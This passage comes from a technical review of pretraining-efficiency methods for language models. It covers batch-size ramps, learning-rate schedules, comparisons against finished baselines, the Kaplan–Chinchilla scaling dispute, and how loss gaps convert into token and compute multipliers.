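The rule also gives a limit on the saving. When the ordinary schedule has lowered the learning rate to a fraction r of its peak, Seesaw's batch is 1/r times its starting size, and each token costs r times as many steps as before. The total number of steps is therefore the original number multiplied by the average of r over the run. For the cosine curve in the paper,

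$$\int_0^1 \cos\left(\frac{\pi x}{2}\right)dx = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.637$$

where x is the fraction of the tokens processed. This leaves 63.7% of the steps, which is where the limit of about 36% comes from. Meterez and colleagues explain that the saving stays below half because the early phase, with its high learning rate and small batches, remains the bottleneck.

The 36% limit applies to that particular curve, a quarter of a cosine wave. The more common half wave, lowered all the way to zero, averages half its peak, so the same argument would give a limit of 50%. Strictly, either limit requires the batch to grow without bound as the learning rate approaches zero, but stopping the quarter-wave ramp at four times the starting batch and letting the learning rate fall normally from there would still save about 34%.

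### Tests of Seesaw

Meterez and colleagues trained models of 150, 300 and 600 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio with AdamW. They increased the batch size slightly each time the cosine schedule would have cut the learning rate by a factor of 1.1. The batch sizes below are in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and those for Seesaw are starting sizes.

| Parameters | Batch size | Final loss, cosine | Final loss, Seesaw | Seesaw minus cosine |
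|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 128 | 3.0282 | 3.0208 | −0.0074 |
| 150 million | 256 | 3.0353 | 3.0346 | −0.0007 |
| 150 million | 512 | 3.0696 | 3.0687 | −0.0009 |
| 150 million | 1,024 | 3.1214 | 3.1318 | +0.0104 |
| 300 million | 128 | 2.8531 | 2.8452 | −0.0079 |
| 300 million | 256 | 2.8591 | 2.8561 | −0.0030 |
| 300 million | 512 | 2.8696 | 2.8700 | +0.0004 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 2.9369 | 2.9490 | +0.0121 |
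| 600 million | 256 | 2.6904 | 2.6883 | −0.0021 |
| 600 million | 512 | 2.6988 | 2.6944 | −0.0044 |
| 600 million | 1,024 | 2.7128 | 2.7132 | +0.0004 |

The estimated critical batch size is roughly 256 sequences for the smallest model, 512 for the middle one and 1,024 for the largest. At those sizes, the losses with Seesaw and cosine differ by less than 0.001 nats, and Seesaw takes about 36% fewer steps. At the smallest batch sizes, Seesaw reaches a slightly lower loss, even though the learning rates were the best ones for cosine. The losses were equally close in a further test on the 150-million-parameter model with tuned weight decay.

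A larger constant batch also saves steps. Seesaw with a starting batch of 256 takes about as many steps as a constant batch of 400. A rough interpolation between the table's cosine losses at 256 and 512 suggests that the 150-million-parameter model would reach a loss of about 3.06 with a constant batch of 400, compared with 3.035 for Seesaw. So the ramp seems to reach a lower loss in the same number of steps, at least near the critical batch size and with these settings.

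The method fails above the critical batch size. The 150-million model already does 0.010 nats worse with Seesaw at a starting batch of 1,024, and the gap widened as the starting batch increased to 8,192. The rule assumes that noise dominates the gradient, which is no longer true with batches that large. Meterez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-dimensional parabola and no noise. Normalized updates have the same length however close the weight is to the minimum, so the weight jumps back and forth across it. Only a lower learning rate can help, because there is no noise for a larger batch to average away.

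### Raising the learning rate with the batch

Each time Merrill and colleagues measure a doubling in the critical batch size, they double the batch size and multiply the learning rate by √2, the usual adjustment for Adam-type optimizers.

They tested this against the two constant-batch OLMo runs from the previous section, with the same model size, the same 608 billion tokens and the same final decay over another 50 billion. The ramp began at 1,024 documents per batch, moved to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and reached 4,096 after 503 billion.

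| Batch size (documents) | Steps | Loss before the final decay | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 100% | 2.6057 | 2.5486 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 57% | 2.5891 | 2.5433 |
| 4,096 throughout | 25% | 2.5962 | 2.5506 |

The ramp took 43% fewer steps than the small-batch run and ended with a loss 0.005 nats lower. Because each schedule was run only once, it is safer to say that the ramp matched the small batch than that it beat it. Losses on other text also suggest a match. The ramp's loss was slightly lower on C4, a standard collection of web text, but slightly higher on the Pile, another collection, and on the correct answers to question-answering tests.

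The constant batch of 4,096 in the last row saved 75% of the steps and ended with a loss only 0.002 nats above that of the small-batch run, which makes the ramp look less necessary. A developer who mainly wanted to reduce the number of steps could reasonably prefer the constant batch to the ramp.

Meterez and colleagues argue that raising the learning rate with the batch size will eventually make training diverge. Suppose each change divides the learning rate by α and multiplies the batch size by β. Under their noise assumption, schedules with the same value of α√β should give similar losses, but each change multiplies the effective learning rate by √β/α.

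| At each change | α | β | α√β | Effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the learning rate | 2 | 1 | 2 | halves |
| Seesaw | √2 | 2 | 2 | stays the same |
| Quadruple the batch only | 1 | 4 | 2 | doubles |
| Double the batch, raise the learning rate by √2 | 1/√2 | 2 | 1 | doubles |

An effective learning rate that keeps doubling eventually exceeds the largest stable value. Seesaw is therefore the most aggressive ramp in its family that avoids this. In tests on the 150-million-parameter model, schedules that raised the batch size faster than Seesaw tended to end with a higher loss, as the theory predicts.

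The proof, however, assumes that the doublings never stop, and Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch only twice. Their measured critical batch size levelled off at around 4,096 documents, so they would have had no reason to continue under their rule. Their large-batch control used the ramp's final batch size and final base learning rate from early in training and finished with a normal loss, so those settings were evidently stable for this model. The underlying cosine schedule did little to help, since they had planned it for 4 trillion tokens and it had lowered the learning rate by only about 5% after 608 billion.

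The table also shows that the two methods have different aims. The value of α√β is 1 when neither setting changes. According to Meterez and colleagues' own theory, raising the learning rate by a factor of √2 with each doubling of the batch size imitates a run with a constant learning rate and batch size, while Seesaw imitates a run with a falling learning rate. A single run can combine the two, as long as the effective learning rate stays within its stable range. Divergence therefore limits how far a developer can extend the square-root rule, but it is not a flaw in the OLMo run.

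Merrill and colleagues do not appear to have replied in print, and Meterez and colleagues repeat the objection in their ICLR 2026 version. Other work addresses it only indirectly. *Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives a theoretical argument for raising both, but for plain SGD, which lacks the normalization that the objection depends on. Zhou and colleagues tried the square-root rule with AdamW while tripling the batch from 2 to 6 million tokens. The run did not break down, but it was no better than one that kept the learning rate constant. They suggest that the higher learning rate brings back the noise that the larger batch removes.

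### Ramps that aim for a lower loss

In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues use a ramp to improve the model rather than to save steps. They trained two models with the Qwen3 design, a dense one with about 2 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model that has 4 billion parameters but uses only 538 million for each token. The batch size was 2 million tokens for the first 125 billion tokens of training, then 4, 5 and 6 million in successive stages of the same length. The baseline used 4 million throughout.

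At a constant learning rate, the ramp gave a lower training loss and better scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart CMMLU. The advantage persisted when the mixture-of-experts model was trained on another 100 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. But over 500 billion tokens, the ramp takes about 139,600 steps, 12% more than the baseline's 125,000.

Some of the benefit may come from those extra steps. A constant batch of about 3.6 million tokens would be a closer control because it would take as many steps as the ramp. The ramp's advantage also depends on other settings, and it almost vanished by the end of training when Zhou and colleagues cut the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.01.

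The largest controlled tests of when to raise the batch come from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, who trained models of up to 1.1 billion parameters on as many as 1 trillion tokens. Their theory describes plain SGD at a constant learning rate. With a constant batch size B, the loss above its minimum behaves roughly as

$$t^{-s} + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}$$

Here t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, s is larger for easier tasks, and σ² measures the noise. The first term falls as the model takes more steps, whatever the batch size. The second term comes from noise, which a larger batch reduces.

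Small batches early in training therefore allow more steps on the same amount of text. They also leave more noise in the weights, but this noise fades quickly once the batch grows. In the experiments, the loss after a switch soon fell to that of a run that had used the large batch for the same number of steps, although the switched run had processed much less text. Wang and colleagues call this fast catch-up. According to the theory, it is best on hard tasks to keep the batch small for most of the run and raise it late. This held for their language models, where late switches gave a lower loss than early switches or a constant batch for the same number of tokens.

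In one test, loss was lowest when the switch to a larger batch came after about 70% of the tokens. Doubling the batch at that point reduces the number of steps by only 15% compared with keeping the small batch throughout. A ramp designed for the lowest loss can therefore differ a good deal from one designed for the fewest steps.

Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant to the end. Lowering it removes much of the same noise as raising the batch size, so late switching may gain less in an ordinary run. Wang and colleagues report that the catch-up still roughly holds in preliminary tests with a cosine schedule, but they leave the combination of the two schedules largely open.

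### Steps, hours and cost

Meterez and colleagues say Seesaw cuts wall-clock time by about 36%, but they inferred this from step counts and don't report hours or seconds per step. The inference holds if a step takes as long with a large batch as with a small one, which usually requires adding chips as the batch grows.

To estimate the cost of the three-stage ramp on 100 billion tokens, suppose 64 chips take 1.8 seconds to process a batch of 1 million tokens, and twice as many chips can process twice the batch in the same time.

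| | Steps | Hours | Device-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant batch, 64 chips | 100,000 | 50 | 3,200 |
| Ramp, 64 chips | 68,750 | 50 | 3,200 |
| Ramp, 64 then 128 then 256 chips | 68,750 | 34.4 | 3,200 |
| Ramp, 256 chips reserved throughout | 68,750 | 34.4 | 8,800 |

The ramp saves no time on a fixed set of fully used chips, just as Run B saved none on its original 64 chips. Adding chips at each stage shortens the run by 31% but does not reduce device-hours. If the developer has to reserve all 256 chips from the start and the extra ones sit idle until the batch grows, the shorter run takes up almost three times as many device-hours.

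If the small batch left chips underused, a larger batch uses them more fully, and both hours and device-hours fall. But in that case the constant-batch run was wasting device-hours, and running it on fewer chips would also have saved some.

A ramp can reduce the total computation when it replaces a constant batch that was too large. Lyu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to a fixed loss on 64 GPUs. The constant batch needed 51.3 billion tokens and 127 hours. A ramp from 32 to 128 to 512 sequences needed 34.0 billion tokens, a third fewer, but still took 114 hours because the small batches left the GPUs less busy, cutting throughput by 26%. Changing how the GPUs divided the work at each stage reduced the time to 94 hours. When their system, LIBRA, set the batch sizes and the division of work together, the run took 81 hours.

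These savings do reduce the device-hours booked on the cluster, since its size stayed the same. However, they may overstate the benefit of the ramps, because Lyu and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every method. A constant large batch with its own tuned learning rate might have needed fewer tokens.

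## Comparing finished runs instead of points along the way

In an ordinary run, the learning rate reaches its lowest value only at the end, and much of the noise in the weights disappears only then. A run stopped halfway therefore has a higher loss than one whose schedule was set to end at that point. Researchers who compare recipes at intermediate points can mistake this difference for a speed-up.

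### Why the loss drops when the learning rate falls

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss surface as a steep valley with a river sloping gently downhill along the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides of the valley but travel downstream quickly, while at a low rate they stay close to the river but travel slowly. The measured loss is the height of the river plus the height of the weights above it. When the learning rate falls at the end of a run, the weights settle towards the river, and the loss drops to a level that depends on how far downstream they have travelled.

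They tested this picture by mixing the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions. The loss dipped and rose again between two checkpoints from the constant phase, as it would along a straight line across a valley. It changed smoothly in one direction between two checkpoints from the decay phase. The paper's proofs assume the valley, which remains a conjecture about real models.

The final learning-rate decay can lower the loss a lot. In the small-batch OLMo run from the previous section, it lowered the loss by 0.057 nats while adding only 8% more text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that with a WSD schedule, the loss starts to fall much faster as soon as the learning rate starts to decay, while with a cosine schedule the improvement slows towards the end. A WSD run can therefore look worse than a cosine run for most of training and still finish with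 the same loss.

A cosine run that stops early has the same problem. When a schedule designed to lower the learning rate to 10% of its peak is 25% longer than the run, the rate is still at 19% of its peak when training stops. When the schedule is twice as long as the run, the rate is at 55%. Hoffmann and colleagues tried schedules up to five times too long and found that the loss was clearly worse once the excess passed 25%. They also trained each model size for four different lengths and looked for the lowest loss at each FLOP count, which always came from the last 15% of a run.

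### The unfinished-schedule error

In an invented example, a baseline and a new method each run for 100,000 steps, with a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero. The new method skips some of the model's layers, so its steps take 1.08 seconds instead of 1.8. It finishes after 30 hours with a loss of 2.84, while the baseline takes 50 hours.

| | Steps by hour 30 | Learning rate at hour 30 | Loss at hour 30 |
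|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 100,000 | 0 | 2.84 |
| Baseline planned for 50 hours | 60,000 | 35% of peak | 2.89 |
| Baseline planned for 30 hours | 60,000 | 0 | 2.84 |

With only the first two runs, a paper would report that the new method is 0.05 nats ahead at hour 30. If the long baseline reached 2.84 at hour 40, the paper might also claim a 1.33x speed-up. The third run shows that there is no speed-up, because the baseline could also have reached 2.84 in 30 hours if its schedule had ended there.

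Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) describe this error in *No Train No Gain* and report finding it in the papers that introduced four of the six methods they tested. In their version of the example, the two runs end with similar performance, and they warn that a shorter baseline might have done about as well. In that case, the size of the real speed-up depends on how much the baseline improved over its last 40,000 steps.

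They propose training every method to a fixed budget and comparing only the final results. The learning-rate schedule must also use the same unit as the budget. With a budget of 30 hours, a cosine schedule should bring every method to half its peak rate at hour 15, however many steps it has taken. The number of steps per hour can change even within one run. For instance, a method that starts with a shallow model and deepens it later takes more than half its steps in the first half of the time.

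### Six methods against a finished baseline

Kaddour and colleagues tested six methods this way. Two change the model during training. Layer stacking trains a shallow model first and doubles its depth by copying its layers, while layer dropping skips randomly chosen layers. Two select which examples to learn from. Selective backprop favours those with the highest loss, and RHO loss favours those on which the model's loss is high compared with that of a small model trained on separate text. The last two are optimizers. Lion uses only the sign of each entry in an averaged gradient, and Sophia scales its updates by an estimate of the loss surface's curvature. Sophia's developers had claimed it was twice as fast as AdamW in steps, compute and hours.

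The experiments used two older kinds of language model. BERT, here with 120 million parameters, learns to fill in masked words, and T5-Base learns to restore missing passages. Each run had a single GPU and a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours, standardised to the speed of a reference machine. After pre-training, BERT was scored on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and T5 on a test of following written instructions. Scores are averages over three runs, and higher is better.

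| | BERT, 6 h | BERT, 12 h | BERT, 24 h | T5, 6 h | T5, 12 h | T5, 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 39.2 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | – | – | – |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Baseline for the optimizers | 77.0 | 77.8 | 77.9 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
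| Lion | 62.0 | 72.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

(The BERT optimizer tests have their own baseline because they used a different number format.)

Layer stacking came closest to a real gain. With T5, it scored higher after 6 hours than the baseline did after 12, so it was more than twice as fast on this test at the shortest budget. By 24 hours, the baseline had overtaken it, and layer stacking's advantage in training loss had almost disappeared. With BERT, layer stacking was still 1.1 points ahead at 24 hours, but the baseline's score varied by about that much between runs. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests, the two scored almost the same (58.7 and 58.6). Kaddour and colleagues conclude that none of the methods improved on the baseline's test scores at 24 hours.

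Selecting examples takes time, which might have cancelled out a real benefit, so Kaddour and colleagues repeated the 12-hour BERT test without counting that time. RHO loss then had a slightly lower validation loss than the baseline (2.19 against 2.21) but a lower GLUE score, and selective backprop still showed no clear gain. Sophia also showed no speed-up when they ignored the time spent on its curvature estimates. So the overhead was not the only reason these methods failed to help.

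The study finished every schedule, tuned the settings and counted the extra time per step. Because it made these corrections together, its results don't show how much of each original speed-up came from an unfinished baseline. Its budgets were also small. Results from a day on one GPU are weak evidence about models with billions of parameters trained for weeks, and a single GPU cannot test RHO loss as its developers intended, with extra machines choosing the examples. Neither model learned by predicting the next token, which is how most large language models now learn.

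Later work supports comparing finished runs more clearly than it supports general pessimism about new methods. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, found that at every length they checked, the best cosine run was the one planned to end at that length. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, found the same with next-token models trained for up to 32 times the Chinchilla ratio. But six failures do not show that every new recipe will fail, and the reported factor of two for Muon came later and from much larger runs.

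### Branching several decays from one run

To measure how many tokens a baseline needs to reach a given loss, a researcher may have to train it from scratch at several lengths, which takes a lot of compute. WSD requires less. The researcher trains one long run, called the trunk, at a constant learning rate and saves checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, the researcher trains a short branch with a decreasing learning rate to get the final loss for that length, while the trunk continues unchanged.

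Suppose a researcher wants results at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter. Four separate runs process a total of 70 tokens per parameter. If the runs instead share a trunk, and the learning rate decays over the last 10% of each length, the trunk needs to reach only 22.5 and the four branches add 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The total is 29.5, or 42% of what the separate runs process. Hägele and colleagues estimate the same proportion for the compute used in the whole set of Chinchilla experiments, 2.36 × 10²³ FLOPs instead of 5.59 × 10²³.

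The saving is useful only if the branches reach the same losses as separate runs. Hägele and colleagues tested this with models of 33 to 360 million parameters, training each for three different lengths. With a decay over the last 20% of steps, the branches reached almost exactly the same losses as separate cosine runs. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.2 on standard tests with WSD and 46.3 with cosine. The two schedules also matched at 8 billion parameters, but that test was a short run of 12 billion tokens.

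Developers now use branches in full-scale training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes branching off the main run whenever the team needed a finished checkpoint. In the team's preliminary tests on a smaller model, WSD schedules with long decays beat cosine on both loss and test scores at 500,000 steps, or about 2 trillion tokens.

Not every experiment has had this result. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compared the schedules on a 125-million-parameter model trained with NorMuon, a variant of Muon. WSD ended with a higher loss than a tuned cosine schedule at both one and two times the Chinchilla ratio. The paper tried only two peak learning rates for WSD, so better tuning might have closed the gap. It also points out that the best peak rate depends on the length of the run, so a single trunk cannot have the ideal rate for all of its branches.

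The length of the decay also affects the final loss. In a small test in *IMU-1* (2026), a decay over the last 20% of training matched cosine's loss of 3.125, while decays over 10% and 30% ended at 3.234 and 3.172. The 10% result is suspect because it is worse than the 3.188 reached with no decay. Hägele and colleagues found a more regular pattern, in which WSD overtook cosine once the decay took up somewhere between 10% and 20% of training. In a run of 200,000 steps, a decay over only 5% nearly matched cosine.

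*Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) suggests one reason why advice on decay length differs. Studies that keep the peak rate fixed find that the best decay covers only part of the run, whereas an analysis that retunes the rate for each decay length finds that it is better to lower it throughout. A branch may therefore end with a slightly higher loss than the best separately trained run. A shortfall that affects both recipes equally does little harm to a comparison. But a decay length that suits only one recipe would bias the result, so each recipe needs its own check against a few separately trained runs.

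Ordinary branches also discard the training done during each decay, because the trunk continues from the checkpoint before it. Wen and colleagues propose a variant, WSD-S, that resumes from the decayed model and raises the learning rate again. In tests on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, with finished checkpoints at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, it reached a lower loss than WSD for the same total compute and did about as well as cosine runs tuned separately for each length. Its drawback for measuring a recipe is that each later result comes from a run that has already gone through earlier decays.

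### Averaging the weights instead

Weight averaging avoids the decay altogether. If the weights bounce between the sides of a valley, their average lies close to the river. The training run itself continues at a constant learning rate, and the researcher evaluates a running average:

$$\text{new average} = \tau \times \text{old average} + (1 - \tau) \times \text{current weights}$$

A value of τ closer to 1 averages the weights over a longer stretch of training. Averaging requires little more than storage for an extra copy of the weights, and it gives a usable loss at every step.

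Zhang and colleagues counted steps this way in their study of the critical batch size. They compared the method with cosine schedules that had 0.9, 1 and 1.1 times as many steps, and with WSD schedules that had three different decay lengths. Averaging was about as efficient as either schedule, and it did best with large batches.

Hägele and colleagues had less success with averaging, which greatly improved their constant-rate runs but did not close the gap to the decayed runs. They averaged over windows of fixed length, and the best windows were no longer than 2,500 steps. In *Anytime Pretraining*, Meterez and colleagues instead averaged over more steps as the run grew, so that the weight given to any step halves each time the run gets about 4% longer.

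With that change, a single constant-rate run stayed close to separately tuned cosine runs at nearly every length. In the fairest test, they chose the settings at 4 times the Chinchilla ratio and continued without retuning. For a model with 150 million parameters, the average was never more than 0.0051 nats worse than cosine between 4 and 32 times the ratio. For a model with 300 million, it was better than cosine at every length they checked between 4 and 16 times the ratio. The same settings did worse than cosine at the Chinchilla ratio itself, so the method is less reliable early in a run.

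These models are small, and the experiments used AdamW without weight decay, which most large runs include. It is also unclear whether the growing memory alone explains the better result, because the two studies differed in other settings. Until larger tests resolve these questions, averaging is a convenient way to estimate a finished loss, but researchers should confirm the estimate with a few decayed runs. They also need to average both recipes or neither, because comparing the averaged weights of a new method with the raw weights of an unfinished baseline repeats the original error in another form.

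### How much the schedule explained in the Kaplan–Chinchilla dispute

Unfinished schedules also came up in a well-known disagreement about how large a model should be. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as the 0.73 power of training compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, which means making both about 3.2 times larger.

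Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's group used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and took the losses for shorter training from points along the way. Those losses were too high, which made short training look less effective than it was. The explanation is plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether the error was large enough to change the exponent.

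Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's set-up and changing one thing at a time. Their starting point corresponds to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's group obtained before adjusting for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

| Change, added to the ones above unless noted | Exponent |
|---|---|
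| Reproduction of Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match a cosine decay to each training length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer and batch size, with no decay | 0.50 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run moved the exponent by only 0.03, about a tenth of the total change. In the last row, the exponent reaches Hoffmann's value with a constant learning rate. The warmup mattered more because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for some small models was as long as the optimal training run.

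In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) also find that the schedule accounts for only a small part of the gap. They attribute most of it to Kaplan's group leaving embedding parameters out of the parameter count. These parameters represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. In their tests on models of under 5 million parameters, leaving them out changed the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74. Replacing a constant learning rate with cosine schedules of several lengths left the exponent at 0.49.

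The decay still clearly reduced the loss, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grew with compute. The decay probably changed the exponent so little because all the models were at a similar stage of the schedule. The best runs used less than 10 billion of the schedule's 131 billion tokens, by which point the learning rate had fallen by less than 1.5%. If every loss measured at a given compute budget is too high by about the same amount, the best model size stays the same. We can't assume equal errors when comparing recipes, because some recipes gain more from the decay than others, occasionally enough to reverse their order.

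## Turning a gap in loss into a multiple

Two recipes often finish with losses only a few hundredths of a nat apart, and the token multiple that a given gap represents can depend on the length of the run. A lead of 0.01 nats can be equivalent to training on 8% more tokens in a short run and 18% more in a long one.

### Reading the token ratio off a curve

To turn a gap in loss into a token ratio, researchers start with finished baseline runs of several lengths. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) train AdamW at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the Chinchilla ratio and fit a curve to the final losses. They find the number of tokens at which this curve reaches a new optimizer's final loss, and divide that number by the number of tokens the new optimizer used.

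For a model of fixed size, the usual curve is

$$L(D) = F + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where D is the number of training tokens and F, B and β are fitted constants. F combines the first two terms of Hoffmann's formula, the irreducible loss and the loss from the model's limited size. If the new recipe reaches a loss of L_new with D_new tokens, the token ratio is

$$\text{token ratio} = \frac{1}{D_{\text{new}}}\left(\frac{B}{L_{\text{new}} - F}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

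Four runs are barely enough to fit three constants. The formula also has no solution if the new recipe's loss is below F, because the baseline could never reach that loss at the same model size.

### A worked example

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted Hoffmann's formula to 240 of the original runs, which they recovered from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure:

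$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

For a model with 1 billion parameters, the size term is 0.3572. The data term is 0.3557 after 20 billion tokens (the Chinchilla ratio) and 0.1662 after 160 billion (8 times that ratio). The baseline's final losses are therefore 2.530 and 2.341.

Suppose a new recipe ends 0.01 nats lower at 20 billion tokens. To match it with the same model, the baseline has to lower its data term from 0.3557 to 0.3457. The term shrinks as the 0.3658 power of the tokens, so

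$$\text{token ratio} = \left(\frac{0.3557}{0.3457}\right)^{1/0.3658} = 1.029^{2.734} \approx 1.08$$

The baseline needs about 21.6 billion tokens. At 160 billion tokens, the same gap of 0.01 is a drop from 0.1662 to 0.1562, and the token ratio is 1.18.

| Gap in final loss | Token ratio at 20 billion tokens | Token ratio at 160 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1.08x | 1.18x |
| 0.03 nats | 1.27x | 1.72x |
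| 0.1 nats | 2.5x | 12x |

On this curve, training on 1% more tokens lowers the loss by about 0.0013 nats at 20 billion tokens and 0.0006 at 160 billion. Dividing a small gap in loss by the figure for the relevant token count gives the approximate percentage of extra tokens that would lower the loss by the same amount.

The gap in loss between two recipes can shrink while the speed-up stays constant. A recipe that always needs half the baseline's tokens would be 0.080 nats ahead at 20 billion tokens and 0.037 ahead at 160 billion. If the gap stayed at 0.080, the speed-up would be growing. For this reason, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) treats the speed-up as a function of the target loss, and a single figure describes one point on that function.

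### Letting the baseline use a larger model

The 12x in the table would require training the 1-billion-parameter baseline on almost 2 trillion tokens. A developer who only wanted the lower loss would train a larger model instead. To allow for this, the compute multiplier can be calculated from the baseline run, at any model size, that reaches the new recipe's loss with the least compute.

With a gap of 0.1 nats at 160 billion tokens, the target is 2.2406. Subtracting the constant 1.8172 leaves 0.4234 for the size and data terms together. FLOPs are lowest when 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would lower the loss equally, which means

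$$0.3478 \times \text{size term} = 0.3658 \times \text{data term}$$

The size term must then be 0.2170 and the data term 0.2064. Solving each for its variable gives a model of 4.19 billion parameters trained on 88.6 billion tokens. By the rule of 6, that run takes 2.23 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The new recipe used 9.6 × 10²⁰, so the compute multiplier is 2.3x.

After training, the larger model needs roughly 4.2 times as much arithmetic as the small one each time someone uses it, and more memory. A developer who chose 1 billion parameters to limit those requirements can't treat the two models as equivalent, so the 12x figure is closer to the right comparison for them.

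Resizing only the baseline can even hide a real improvement. With a gap of 0.01 nats at 160 billion tokens, the token ratio is 1.18x. But a baseline of 2.4 billion parameters could reach the same loss with 52 billion tokens and 21% fewer FLOPs than the new recipe, a compute multiplier of 0.79x. The multiplier is below 1 because the new recipe is tested on a small model trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, while the baseline is resized to use less compute. It doesn't mean that the new recipe makes training worse.

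A ladder of runs avoids the mismatch. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses each recipe to train models of increasing size, each for its compute-optimal length. The multiplier is the ratio of the FLOPs at which the two ladders reach the same loss. In the worked example, the 20-billion-token run is close to compute-optimal, so a gap of 0.01 nats corresponds to a multiplier of 1.08x whether the baseline's model size is fixed or free to change.

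### Errors from the curve

Some papers draw straight lines between the measured losses instead of fitting a formula. Loss curves flatten as training continues, so a straight line between two points lies above the true curve and makes the baseline look slower than it is. Suppose the only baseline runs in the worked example were those at 20 and 160 billion tokens, and the new recipe was 0.1 nats ahead at 20 billion. A straight line would give a token ratio of 4.7x, while the formula gives 2.5x. Plotting the loss against the logarithm of the tokens reduces the error, but the line still gives 3.0x. Adding baseline runs near the target works better.

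*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method of calculating the multiple can matter when the gain is small. The paper tests a learned encoding of token positions in models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, it finds that the baseline needs 3.4% more compute to match the new encoding at the largest size. It also fits a formula with a floor for the irreducible loss. Any floor between 0.3 and 1.0 nats fits the baseline's five losses with a typical error below 0.006 nats, yet the multiplier at the largest size ranges from 0.98x to 1.12x. A value below 1 is impossible here, because the new encoding had the lower loss.

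The worked example has the same weakness. Besiroglu and colleagues also give Hoffmann's original constants to more decimal places than the published text:

$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.2849}}$$

For the 1-billion-parameter model at 20 billion tokens, the original and refitted constants give losses within 0.001 nats of each other. At 160 billion tokens, a gap of 0.01 nats converts to 1.15x with the original constants and 1.18x with the refitted ones, while a gap of 0.1 nats converts to 5.3x and 12x, respectively. The refit is more trustworthy, since Hoffmann's group confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. But the 12x depends on the curve at 2 trillion tokens, and the original runs used no more than 500 billion.

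Fitted constants are a poor basis for comparing recipes. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, fitted Hoffmann's formula separately to five optimizers. When they left out one run at a time, AdamW's constant A varied by almost its own size (4,966 ± 4,612), but the predicted losses barely moved because changes in one constant cancelled changes in another. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) found A to be 4.26 million or 239 on the same Wikipedia data, depending on which combinations of model size and training length went into the fit. If larger models always get proportionally more text, it is hard to separate the effects of model size and amount of text on the loss.

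Volkova's group fixed the five constants at AdamW's values and gave every other optimizer two multipliers, one on the number of parameters and one on the number of tokens. This more than halved the error in predicting the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from smaller ones. The multiplier on parameters stayed close to 1, so the one on tokens is effectively a token ratio. For SOAP it was 2.57 on one family of models. With measured seconds in place of tokens, SOAP's multiplier was 1.44. They caution that these multipliers apply only within the range of model sizes and training lengths they tested, and the method assumes a constant ratio across that range.

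Sometimes the formula itself has the wrong form. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula to models of up to 983 million parameters and used it to predict the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0174 nats. On the worked example's curve, an error of that size could be mistaken for a speed-up of 1.15x at 20 billion tokens or 1.35x at 160 billion. A formula in which the benefit of more text depends on model size cut the error to 0.0056 nats.

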